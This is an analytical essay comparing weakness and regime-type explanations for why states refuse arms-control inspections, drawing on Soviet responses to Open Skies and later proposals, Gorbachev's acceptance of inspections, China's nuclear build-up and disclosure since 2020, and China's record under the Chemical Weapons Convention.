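A government that reports its arms trade may still refuse inspectors. The United States had been one of the most regular contributors to the Register, but in 2001, the year participation peaked, it rejected visits to its biological facilities. A closer measure of a country's willingness to admit inspectors would be whether it has accepted the Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives the agency's inspectors wider access to nuclear sites and information.

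A government chooses what to reveal in a UN form and can leave lines blank, but an inspector may see things it never meant to show. Under both the regime and the weakness explanations, states refuse transparency because of that risk, and a voluntary report on imported tanks carries little of it.

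## Soviet refusals in the 1950s

In the 1950s, American negotiators asked the Soviet Union to let foreigners inspect its military directly, not just to fill in a form, as the United Nations asks governments to do. Soviet leaders refused most of these requests but made offers of their own. Comparing the offers with the refusals gives some of the best evidence of what they wanted to protect.

### Control posts and Open Skies

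On 10 May 1955 the Soviet government proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and China cut their armed forces to between 1 and 1.5 million each, and that all states give up nuclear weapons in stages. International inspectors would staff control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they would notice an army assembling for a surprise attack. *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 1990) judges that the two sides were by then close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty.

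Ten weeks later, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower made a different offer, under which each country would give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let its aircraft photograph them. The proposal became known as Open Skies. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), the reaction of the Soviet party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was "100 percent negative". He said the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information that each side's intelligence services already had, and would leave both sides' weapons as they were. Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, agreed with him "as a military man". When Eisenhower remarked that Zhukov would have given a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy, both Russians replied that this was true in wartime.

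American records differ on whether Khrushchev thought the offer was sincere. Ambassador Charles Bohlen, who wrote the account of the buffet, noted that Khrushchev did. But the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Eisenhower told his advisers a week later that Khrushchev had called it impractical and mainly propaganda. Khrushchev had then asked him to accept the Soviet plan of 10 May instead. Eisenhower replied that he would accept the Soviet plan if the Soviets accepted his, and Khrushchev left without answering.

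Premier Nikolai Bulganin gave further reasons in a September letter to Eisenhower, objecting among other things that the plan left out military bases in other countries. According to an American chronology in an online archive run by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, the United States offered in October to extend the flights to its overseas bases. The Soviet Union still refused. In December the UN General Assembly recommended giving priority to both plans, and in February 1956 Bulganin again declined aerial inspection. The overseas bases were therefore not the main obstacle.

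The Soviet position on inspection varied a good deal from one proposal to another.

| Proposal | What foreigners could learn | Contact with Soviet citizens | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control posts, 1955 | Large movements of troops and equipment | Constant | Proposed it |
| Aerial photography, 1955 | Where bases and factories were | Very little | Refused |
| Compulsory visits to check for underground nuclear tests | Whatever lay near the site | Brief | Refused, but would consider voluntary visits |
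| Inspection of bases in Antarctica, 1959 | Nothing about the Soviet Union itself | Little | Accepted |
| Full inspection after complete disarmament, 1959 | Little of military value by then | Constant | Proposed it |

Soviet leaders preferred control posts to aircraft, although a government that mainly feared contact between foreigners and its own people would have been expected to prefer aircraft. Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the posts were meant to show any forward movement of national forces, and Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare. Posts at known junctions would have warned of an invasion without revealing the location of everything else. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the Soviet Union accepted inspection under the Antarctic Treaty, which showed that it did not reject inspectors on principle.

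In 1959 the Soviet Union put a disarmament plan to the UN that would have widened inspection in step with disarmament. The Soviet government acknowledged that disarmament required inspectors to enter military sites, but feared that until disarmament was complete, other states could use what the inspectors learned against Soviet security. Widening inspection gradually would make sense for a state whose secrets were military, because it would have few of them left once it had disarmed. A ruler who feared scrutiny at home would have had as much to hide after disarmament as before.

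However, a government takes little risk in offering inspections that it expects others to reject, or that would begin only after the whole world had disarmed. Nobody tested either Soviet offer by accepting it outright. The refusals deserve more weight than the offers because they did the Soviet Union more harm, by making it look as if it was hiding something.

### What photographs would have shown

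In 1955 the United States had about 2,400 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 200. American bombers could strike the Soviet Union from bases in Europe, Asia and North Africa, whereas few Soviet bombers could reach the United States. But the Americans had trouble finding their targets, because they still relied partly on photographs that the German air force had taken during the Second World War, which did not cover much of the Soviet interior. An aerial survey would have solved this problem. It would have helped the Soviet Union much less, since Soviet officials could already buy maps and aerial photographs of the United States.

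Eisenhower understood that American military power could look threatening from Moscow. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he said in May 1955 that a member of the Soviet General Staff would be "pretty worried" about America's B-36 bombers, even though Americans tended to disparage them.

Photographs would also have shown how few bombers the Soviet Union had. By the usual account, the Soviet air force flew ten of its new long-range bombers past spectators at an air show in July 1955, then flew them past again with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American analysts went on to predict a Soviet fleet of several hundred, an error that a few flights over Soviet airfields would have corrected.

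Khrushchev later gave much the same explanation in the memoirs he dictated after losing power in 1964. He said that foreign inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was relatively weak, which might have encouraged an attack. This is the most direct evidence for the weakness explanation from any Soviet leader of the period. He was defending his own record and speaking years after the event, but the admission did him no credit, because he had boasted of Soviet strength throughout the 1950s. It also fits what he and Zhukov said at the buffet.

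American officials came to a similar view without the memoirs. Coe and Vaynman quote a top-secret paper written in 1963 for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the American body responsible for these negotiations. According to the paper, the main Soviet concern was military. Access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets to the United States and so improve its ability to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. The second concern was a "fundamental objection" to allowing an authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control. The paper is an outsider's reading of Soviet motives, but the officials who wrote it were preparing for talks and so had an interest in getting it right.

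### The missile gap

Secrecy let Khrushchev claim a strength he did not have. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November 1959 Khrushchev said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in one year. Very few missiles were ready to reach the United States, and each needed hours of preparation on a large open launch pad. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, remembered asking his father how he could say that the country was producing rockets like sausages when it had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that the Americans' beliefs were what mattered.

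Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. Politicians and newspapers warned of this "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The United States had been photographing Soviet territory without permission since July 1956, using the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. The flights found no large missile force, but they covered only part of the country, and analysts could not rule out missiles in the rest. The flights ended when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

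In August 1960 an American satellite returned its first film from orbit, and that one mission covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The intelligence agencies then cut their estimate of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles from 50–100 in June 1961 to 10–25 on 21 September, and they expected no marked increase in the following months. The true figure was probably between four and six. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could answer a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in launching one.

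Secrecy had therefore kept the Americans uncertain for about four years, as one would expect if weakness explained the Soviet refusals. But the boasts also spurred the American build-up, so the Soviet Union was further behind than before when satellites exposed the bluff. Silence might have produced some of the same American caution with less harm to the Soviet position.

After 1961 the Soviet Union could no longer hide how few intercontinental missiles it had, yet it continued to refuse inspection on its territory. This counts against the narrowest version of the weakness explanation, that it refused inspection only to hide that number. Weakness could still explain the refusals, because inspectors could have learned things that satellites could not see, such as the condition of the missiles.

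Weakness gave Khrushchev a motive to mislead, but the bluff also depended on the political system. He could mislead so easily because nobody at home was free to contradict him. No Soviet newspaper could send a reporter to the missile factory, and no member of the Supreme Soviet, the country's nominal parliament, could demand to see the accounts. An American president who falsely claimed to have 250 missiles would have had to convince Congress, which approved the money for missiles.

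Evangelista also notes that Soviet officials who wanted an agreement with Washington often had to tell critics at home that the country was strong enough to make one safely. Some Western analysts believed these claims at a time when the nuclear balance heavily favoured the United States. Soviet claims of strength are therefore poor evidence against the weakness explanation, because both weak and strong governments had reasons to make them.

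### Secrecy about the army

The weakness explanation fits the Soviet army less well, because that army was very large. By Khrushchev's later figures, the Soviet armed forces numbered about 5.8 million in 1955, compared with an American total of 2.8 million at the start of 1956. Moscow could have impressed its rivals by publishing a figure twice as large as theirs. It kept the figure secret until January 1960, by which time it had cut the forces to about 3.6 million. Western analysts generally accept the numbers Khrushchev gave then, according to Evangelista.

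Soviet officials probably kept military figures secret out of habit, whether the figures made the Soviet Union look stronger or weaker than NATO. A wish to avoid alarming NATO is a less likely explanation, because NATO governments already assumed that the Soviet army was enormous and silence did little to reassure them. Khrushchev disclosed the total when he was announcing further cuts and wanted credit for them. No parliament or court had forced him to do so.

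Public maps are another sign that Soviet secrecy continued out of habit after it had lost its military purpose. In 1988 the Soviet Union's chief cartographer admitted that his agency had falsified the maps for decades, moving rivers, roads and towns. The practice may have begun as a precaution against bombers and invading armies. But by the 1980s American satellites had been photographing the country for over 20 years, and the false maps misled mainly Soviet hikers and drivers.

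There is less evidence that the leadership feared foreign contact itself. At Geneva the Americans pressed for a freer flow of books and information, while the Russians, in private conversations, preferred exchanges of people. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the subject had been discussed too briefly to show what the Russians really thought. Still, their preference is consistent with a regime that wanted to control information and would accept foreigners under supervision, because a government can choose which people to exchange and watch them while they are abroad, but has no such control over what people learn from books they have read.

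Soviet secrecy about the army also worried American officials. In January 1956 Dulles argued that a totalitarian system gave the Soviet Union its greatest advantage in ground forces, because it could expand them quickly and quietly. Secrecy can thus help a closed state even in a type of force where it is already stronger, and not only where it is weak.

### Whether Washington would have opened its own territory

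Khrushchev's complaint about espionage had some basis. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records that Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, wanted between 30,000 and 40,000 inspectors and opposed any disarmament agreement unless the Soviet bloc "opened up". In return, the United States would cut its forces from 2.8 million to about 2.5 million in the first year if the Soviet Union made similar cuts, but it would keep its existing nuclear weapons and continue testing. Dulles predicted that the Soviet Union would "never, never agree" and suggested that perhaps a thousand inspectors would be enough to prevent a surprise attack if they concentrated on bombers and missiles.

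The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that by May 1957 American negotiators' main objectives included protection against surprise attack and a start on opening the Soviet Union to inspection. By then they wanted inspection for its own sake as well as to check an agreement. A Soviet leader who suspected this would have had good reason to refuse inspection even if he meant to keep his promises.

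Some American officials and politicians doubted that the United States should accept its own proposals. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs at once during "peaceful" reconnaissance. Dulles answered that the number of aircraft might be quite small. In a later discussion of limited inspection zones, Dulles warned that West Coast members of Congress would strongly oppose opening their areas to Soviet inspectors while the rest of the country stayed closed. Coe and Vaynman also cite a 1954 memorandum in which the CIA warned of a "grave danger" of the Soviet Union exploiting any system for counting and checking armed forces.

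The United States never had to settle these doubts. When Stassen asked the council to approve his plan, one of his conditions was that the United States would have another chance to take "a hard look" before going ahead if the Soviets accepted. So American willingness to be inspected was never fully tested, and neither was the Soviet offer of control posts.

Open Skies is usually described as a failed attempt at cooperation, for example in *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA. Evangelista doubts that the United States wanted a disarmament agreement at all in 1955. He uses game theory to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather disarm together than arm together, but each is tempted to cheat. In deadlock, at least one side would rather keep its weapons even if it could trust the other.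 Evangelista concludes from declassified American documents that the talks were deadlock. Allan Krass likewise writes in SIPRI's *The politics of verification* (1985) that it is "highly misleading" to infer from the official record that checking compliance was the main obstacle to arms control.

If they are right, Soviet refusals did less to prevent a treaty than American governments claimed. That would not explain why the Soviet Union refused, but it would remove one reason to treat the refusals as especially revealing. The United States, the stronger and more democratic country, also avoided a commitment, and the Soviet refusal meant it did not have to admit this.

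Its reasons eventually became public. In 1989 Evangelista obtained the full text of a 1955 memorandum by the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, much of which the Reagan administration had refused to release in 1982. No Soviet law let historians demand the equivalent papers in Moscow, which is why so much of the evidence on the Soviet side comes from Khrushchev's memoirs and remarks that American diplomats wrote down.

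### Gorbachev's reversal

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and within two years his government was offering inspections that went beyond some American proposals. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and the country's military technology was falling further behind. If states become more secretive as they weaken, the Soviet Union should have become less willing to accept inspections.

A defender of the weakness explanation could reply that Soviet nuclear forces were much better able to survive an attack in 1986 than in 1955. By 1986 the Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads, compared with roughly 23,000 for the United States, and it kept many of its warheads on submarines or mobile launchers, so no American first strike could have destroyed them all. But the Soviet Union had been able to retaliate after a first strike since at least the early 1970s, and it still refused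 inspections on its territory for more than a decade after that. Its strength may have made it possible to accept inspections, but cannot explain why it accepted them when it did.

The Politburo's August 1986 debate gives a better idea of what changed. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet side in talks on European security, argued that inspections would also let the Soviet Union learn about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would find weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him, and he left to discuss inspections with the Americans. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that opposition to inspections had basically been an attempt to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

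Shevardnadze's memoir is part of the evidence for Coe and Vaynman's view that the generals were hiding incompetence rather than military secrets. That distinction is hard to maintain for Akhromeyev's divisions, since a badly organised division embarrasses its commander and is also easier to defeat. The politicians probably accepted the risk because they thought an American attack unlikely. Khrushchev, by contrast, had feared that revealing weakness would invite an attack.

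The regime explanation fits the timing better, though not perfectly. Gorbachev was loosening censorship by 1986, and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. But it did not hold contested national elections until 1989 or abolish censorship by law until 1990, so a free press or an independent parliament cannot have forced it to accept inspections. Gorbachev could, however, expect inspections to give him closer oversight of the arms industry.

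## China's nuclear secrecy and the growth of its arsenal since 2020

Gorbachev loosened the Soviet political system and accepted inspections within the same few years, so it is hard to tell how much one depended on the other. China is a clearer test because its nuclear arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020 while the ruling party and leader have stayed the same. If China kept secrets because its force was small, it should have become more open as the force grew.

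### Open about policy, silent about numbers

Chinese officials deny that their country is secretive. They claim to be very open about their intentions, and they argue that each state should decide what to disclose about its forces. The current official text is the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the country's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The government argues there that openness about intentions and policies has the most practical value, and presents its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. It also says that China keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security" and will never join a nuclear arms race. The white paper does not say how many warheads, missiles or submarines China has.

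Wu Riqiang, who explained how first-strike uncertainty protects a small force, traces this position to the early 1990s in a chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016). In 1993 Peng Qingyuan, a member of China's parliament, argued that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals had a duty to disclose first. According to Wu, most Chinese scholars agree that intentions matter more than capabilities. They point out that the United States worries about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not about Britain's. Some also suspect that Washington demands openness it expects Beijing to refuse so that it can use the refusal to discredit China. American agencies had complained that their own government did much the same to the Soviet Union.

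*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) points out that China has never defined how large its promised "minimum" force would be or what counts as the arms race it promises to avoid. In *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (2015), the Chinese physicist Li Bin partly explains the second term by saying that Chinese speakers use it to mean a contest for world dominance. The pledge therefore leaves China free to build more weapons in response to American missile defences. Even a foreign government that believed the whole white paper could not tell whether China planned to have 300 warheads or 3,000.

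Chinese officials also say that trust must come before transparency, and one episode suggests they mean it. In the 1980s and 1990s, by Wu's account, American visitors saw almost all of the facilities where China developed nuclear weapons, as well as its test sites. The Chinese knew that the visitors included intelligence officers. These exchanges ended after a congressional inquiry accused China, in the 1999 Cox Report, of stealing American warhead designs. Neither explanation predicts this openness, because China was then a one-party state with a much smaller arsenal than it has today. But its relations with Washington were better then, so any test of the two explanations since 2020 has to allow for how much those relations have worsened.

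### What Chinese experts expected

Before the build-up, Li Bin predicted that four developments would make China more open about its nuclear weapons. Trade would accustom it to disclosure in some commercial fields, the internet would spread information, and commercial satellites would make some kinds of concealment pointless. The fourth, which bears directly on the weakness explanation, was that China's weapons would become better at surviving an attack. Their safety would then depend on "geographical ambiguity instead of quantitative ambiguity", meaning that knowing the number of missiles would not help an attacker who could not find them.

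Wu took a similar view. He accepted the case for secrecy, and thought China would endanger its deterrent if it revealed the exact number of its weapons, where it stored or deployed them, or the precise range and accuracy of its missiles. But he thought it would lose nothing by revealing roughly how many weapons it had, and might gain something. He recommended a white paper that would set a public ceiling of 300 or 500 warheads, name every type of nuclear weapon China had, and announce that it had stopped producing material for bombs.

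Wu, who had once designed missiles for a state company, attributed China's secrecy to its "traditionally closed political culture" as well as its weakness. He argued that in more open countries, laws require governments to disclose information and citizens press them to do so. China has had a regulation on government information since 2008, and Beijing's city government received 16,888 requests under it in 2013. The regulation also requires government bodies to report each year on how they apply it, but the Ministry of National Defense had never published such a report when Wu wrote.

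### From about 200 warheads to about 620

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outside estimate. The Pentagon includes one in most of its annual reports to Congress. Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, make their own from satellite images, Chinese media and official statements. Earlier editions of their estimates include *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*.

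| Year | Estimated Chinese warheads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2022 | More than 400 | Pentagon |
| 2023 | More than 500 | Pentagon |
| January 2024 | About 500 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| Later in 2024 | More than 600 | Pentagon |
| March 2025 | About 600 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| July 2026 | About 620 | Kristensen and colleagues |

By the Pentagon's figures, China added about 100 warheads a year between 2020 and 2024. Growth then slowed, but the Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to return to roughly its earlier pace.

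The estimates are less certain than their agreement suggests. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos, but commercial satellite images show no widespread loading. If China has not made warheads for them, its arsenal could be closer to 460, which is still about twice the 2020 figure.

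China's arsenal remains far smaller than those of Russia and the United States. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, the same researchers estimate the American military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, six times the Chinese figure. Including retired warheads, Russia has 5,459 and the United States 5,177, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states together have 12,187 warheads, of which China has about 5 per cent.

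China's launchers have changed even more than its warheads. In March 2020 it began building three fields of silos in its northern deserts, with room for 320 solid-fuel missiles, which are quicker to launch than the liquid-fuel missiles it used to rely on. It is also increasing its silos for liquid-fuel missiles from 18 to 48. Including mobile launchers, China now has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that over 300 of them may have missiles. China has also given its missile submarines a longer-range weapon and is building more submarines, including a new class.

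But China is thought to keep nearly all its warheads in storage, separate from their missiles, which leaves few ready to fire. In notes to the 2026 estimates, Kristensen (2026) suggests that about 34 warheads might be on missiles, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

### What China has disclosed since then

China has shown more of its weapons as it has built more of them. It first displayed its nuclear missiles at a parade in 1984, and from 2009 television commentators named each type. At the parade in September 2025, it showed a launcher for a new intercontinental missile, the DF-61, and another vehicle carrying a canister marked "DF-31BJ". The "J" probably stands for the Chinese word for "well", which the army uses for a silo. China has never denied building its three silo fields but has barely acknowledged them, so the letter was one of the clearer official hints that they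 exist.

In September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980. It told the United States, France and some other countries beforehand, but not Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer to China. The white paper cites this notice as a confidence-building measure. China was less forthcoming about tests over its own territory. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) says that China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession into the west of the country that December, with very little public reporting.

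On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile, probably a JL-2, more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. If it was a JL-2, this was the missile's first full-range test. Such tests show other countries that a weapon works without revealing where the other missiles are. Wu had listed flight tests among the disclosures that would strengthen China's deterrent.

China's official documents have revealed little new. In April 2026 China sent a report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, describing the stages by which it would raise the alert level of its nuclear forces in a crisis. An older defence white paper had already described these stages, and Kristensen, in *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, welcomed that disclosure at the time as a new level of openness. The 2025 white paper mentions the reports on military spending that China has sent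 to the United Nations each year since 2007. China is missing from the UN's list for 2025, possibly because its report arrived late.

China has become more secretive about its plutonium. It used to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much it had separated from spent civilian fuel, but it has not done so since 2017. It is building two reactors that could, by some estimates, produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at the 4 kilograms per warhead that Wu assumed in his estimates. China insists that the reactors are for civilian use, and some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make bomb material. The missing reports would have helped outsiders judge China's claim.

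China has become more open about what its weapons can do but not about how many it has or plans to have. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes this as selective transparency on China's own terms. Li's prediction has so far failed. China has not published even a rough total, and although most of the locations he expected it to hide are still hidden, anyone with commercial satellite images can find the new silos, which are the largest new part of the force.

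### The 2023 talks and the Shenzhen declaration

In November 2023 Chinese and American officials held their first arms control consultations in years. China suspended the talks in July 2024 to put pressure on Washington over its arms sales to Taiwan, the same issue that had led China to leave the UN arms register in 1998. China still notified Washington of its Pacific missile test two months later, which suggests that the suspension was not part of a general retreat into secrecy. Neither regime type nor military weakness explains the timing of the suspension, because China's political system and forces had changed little since November.

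According to the Pentagon report that Korda reviewed, Beijing had shown "no appetite" for broader arms control talks or for a missile launch notification agreement with the United States. China does have such an agreement with Russia, whose arsenal is at least as large as the American one. This is consistent with the weakness explanation, because China does not currently treat Russia as a rival. But the agreement also shows that a large gap in numbers does not by itself prevent China from sharing information.

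On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. New START had expired in February, leaving the United States and Russia without a treaty limiting their nuclear forces. The three leaders repeated an older pledge that nuclear war is unwinnable and must never happen, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They agreed to no limits, inspections or data exchanges, and set no date for the dialogue to begin. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi also proposed regular high-level meetings and a crisis communication system.

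The declaration extends China's usual policy to a new forum. Talking about risks and setting up a hotline require a government to explain its behaviour but not to reveal its forces. China still insists that the United States and Russia make large cuts before it accepts limits, but it has not said how large. The white paper states only that all nuclear-armed states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". Without a figure, nobody can tell whether China is setting a condition that the United States and Russia could meet or politely refusing.

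### Whether China is still weak enough to need secrecy

Defenders of the weakness explanation can reply that a larger arsenal can still be vulnerable. In 2013 Wu listed four ways to ensure the ability to retaliate and judged that China had none of them. China has since made progress on each.

| Way to ensure retaliation | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A very large arsenal | About 620 warheads, a sixth of the American stockpile |
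| Very quiet submarines | Longer-range missiles on its submarines and a new class under construction |
| Missiles ready to launch on warning of attack | Probably five early-warning satellites and regular exercises, but most warheads in storage |
| Mobile missiles that keep moving at random | More mobile launchers, usually kept at bases or in tunnels |

China is probably closest to being able to launch on warning. The Pentagon reports that China's satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. This warning would be of little use in a surprise attack if China's warheads were not already on its missiles, but in a crisis China would probably have time to fit them.

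Kristensen and colleagues already consider it impossible for even a large nuclear power to prevent some Chinese retaliation, because the launchers are in tunnels scattered across vast mountainous areas. Wu, however, found that retaliation was far from assured as late as 2010. The two assessments may apply different standards, since "some" retaliation could mean a single missile. China's force has also grown a great deal since 2010.

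Chinese leaders must also consider future American weapons. In the white paper they object to Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system that would include interceptors in space. The Pentagon had awarded 18 contracts for prototypes of these interceptors by December 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). The existing American system is not designed to stop a Chinese attack, but Beijing cannot be sure that Golden Dome will be limited in the same way.

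Suppose China has 400 warheads that can reach the United States, and 10 per cent of them survive an American first strike. If missile defences can stop 30 of the 40 survivors, 10 reach their targets. If the United States doubles its defences so that they can stop 60, none do. To get 10 through again, China would need 700 warheads or a survival rate of 17.5 per cent. On these invented figures, a country could triple its arsenal and still have reason to feel insecure.

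Conventional precision weapons could have a similar effect by destroying missiles before launch. Li listed them in 2015 among the American capabilities that worried Chinese experts. China has since reduced this danger by placing its new silo fields deep inland, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

China may well still be weak in the sense that matters most, which is whether enough of its weapons would survive an attack and get through defenses. But this weakness justifies only some of its secrecy. China has good reason to hide where it stores its warheads, where its mobile launchers would go in a crisis, and which silos contain missiles. An attacker that can't tell which of 320 silos are loaded has to target them all, which takes 640 warheads at two per silo. If it knew that only 100 were loaded, and which ones, it would need 200.

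A rough total gives an attacker none of this information. The United States already estimates the total at about 600 and presumably plans its missile defences accordingly. An exact figure would help only an attacker that had already found nearly every missile, which is unlikely because so many launchers are in tunnels. Even that attacker would gain nothing from a round number or a ceiling. China's continued silence therefore suggests that something other than weakness keeps the total secret, though it does not refute the weakness explanation as a whole.

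### Secrecy that hides growth

China's secrecy once concealed its weakness, but it may now conceal how fast its arsenal is growing. If China had followed Wu's advice in 2016 and announced a ceiling of 300 warheads, it would have had to break its word or publicly raise the limit within about six years. Even a ceiling of 500 would have lasted only until 2023 or 2024. Without a published figure, China can keep calling its force the minimum, whatever its size.

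Several of China's choices fit this account. It stopped reporting its plutonium about three years before work on the silo fields began. Its officials call the Pentagon's figures exaggerated but do not give their own. The public learned of the silo fields only in 2021, when independent researchers found them in satellite images. None of this proves a plan to hide the buildup, and the silo fields are evidence against one. A government that wanted above all to hide its growth would be unlikely to have built 320 silos in open desert, where satellites were bound to see them.

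Outsiders have both overestimated and underestimated China's arsenal. In 1984 the American Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon later estimated for that year. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of American nuclear forces, as saying in 2025 that "China has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made." That cannot be true of the older projections. But the recent surprises have probably made American officials more willing to believe high estimates, and China gives them no official figure to check those estimates against.

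According to Semafor's summary, Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the build-up came largely from a belief in Beijing that perceived Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. In his account, the wider aim was to undermine Americans' confidence in their country's "overall dominance". If Zhao is right, China wanted to look stronger, and complete secrecy would have defeated that purpose. Parades, long-range tests and silos that can be counted in satellite images would serve it well, but publishing an official total might not, since it would draw attention to the fact that China has a sixth as many warheads as the United States.

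Zhao also notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy. This is harder to explain by weakness. A weak state has to hide its secrets from its rival, which may mean telling few people at home, but it can still tell its own specialists the general purpose of its forces. Wu complained in 2016 that China had never released its plans for developing nuclear weapons, which prevented public debate about them. He thought a modern government should inform its taxpayers before foreigners, and found that China often did the opposite. For example, Russians could tour the destroyer *Guangzhou* in 2007, but the Chinese public had to wait until 2010.

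A government may also be silent about its plans because it hasn't settled on any. Wu gives the example of the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill with radiation more than with blast. China mastered the technology in the 1980s but never deployed it. Foreigners who asked what it was for got no clear answer because, according to Wu, the government had not yet decided. That explanation is less convincing for 320 silos, which are too expensive to build without a purpose in mind.

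Secrecy seems to have misled China's leaders too. In early 2024 the press reported an American intelligence finding that corruption had left some missile silos with faulty lids. China had removed the commander of its missile force the previous summer, after a corruption investigation. Any state would hide a weakness like this from a rival, but such faults are also to be expected where no newspaper or parliamentary committee can question the armed forces.

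### What would make the claim testable

The weakness explanation cannot be tested against China's secrecy unless its proponents specify how strong China must be before it should be expected to open up. Parity with the United States in warhead numbers is a poor threshold, though the simplest. If China adds 100 warheads a year and the American stockpile stays at 3,700, the two will not be equal until the late 2050s. Lee and Lee expect parity by the early to mid-2030s, whereas Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the present expansion will lead to it. Parity is also more than China says it needs. Li wrote that a "small and survivable" force is enough for security.

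Survivability is a better standard. Britain and France have smaller arsenals than China, and Wu attributes their greater openness to the quiet submarines that each keeps on patrol. China would meet this standard if it could keep at least one submarine at sea that American forces could not reliably track, armed with missiles that could reach the United States from waters near China. A working launch-on-warning system, with warheads on the missiles, would also meet it. In either case, publishing the rough size of its arsenal would not help an attacker disarm China.

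American missile defences complicate this standard because each improvement gives China a new reason to feel insecure. Anyone using it should therefore decide in advance what size of defences to assume. They could then ask, for example, whether the warheads on a single undetected submarine would outnumber the interceptors able to stop them. If so, and China still published no warhead total for several years without a serious crisis over Taiwan, weakness could no longer explain its secrecy.

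The other accounts imply different timing for disclosure. If secrecy mainly hides growth, China should disclose a total soon after it stops expanding its arsenal, because it would have no further increases to hide and might want credit for restraint. If secrecy comes from the political system, it should outlast both the build-up and the weakness. If China published a total without a change in its politics, that would be strong evidence against the regime explanation, at least for nuclear numbers.

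## China's record under the chemical weapons and test ban treaties

China will not publish a warhead total, but since 1997 it has let foreign inspectors into its chemical factories hundreds of times. It also hosts stations that send data abroad under the nuclear test ban treaty, which it has never ratified. China has the same political system and armed forces in each case, so its different responses must depend on what each kind of inspection involves. If China refuses because it is weak, it should resist inspections that would help an attacker. If it refuses because of its political system, it should also resist inspections that merely let foreigners look inside Chinese institutions.

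### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It took effect in April 1997 and had 193 members by July 2025. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, employs the convention's inspectors.

Each member first declares its chemical weapons and any factory that has made them since 1946. It also reports every year on civilian plants that handle chemicals with possible military uses. These chemicals range from nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, to phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and industry now uses in bulk to make plastics.

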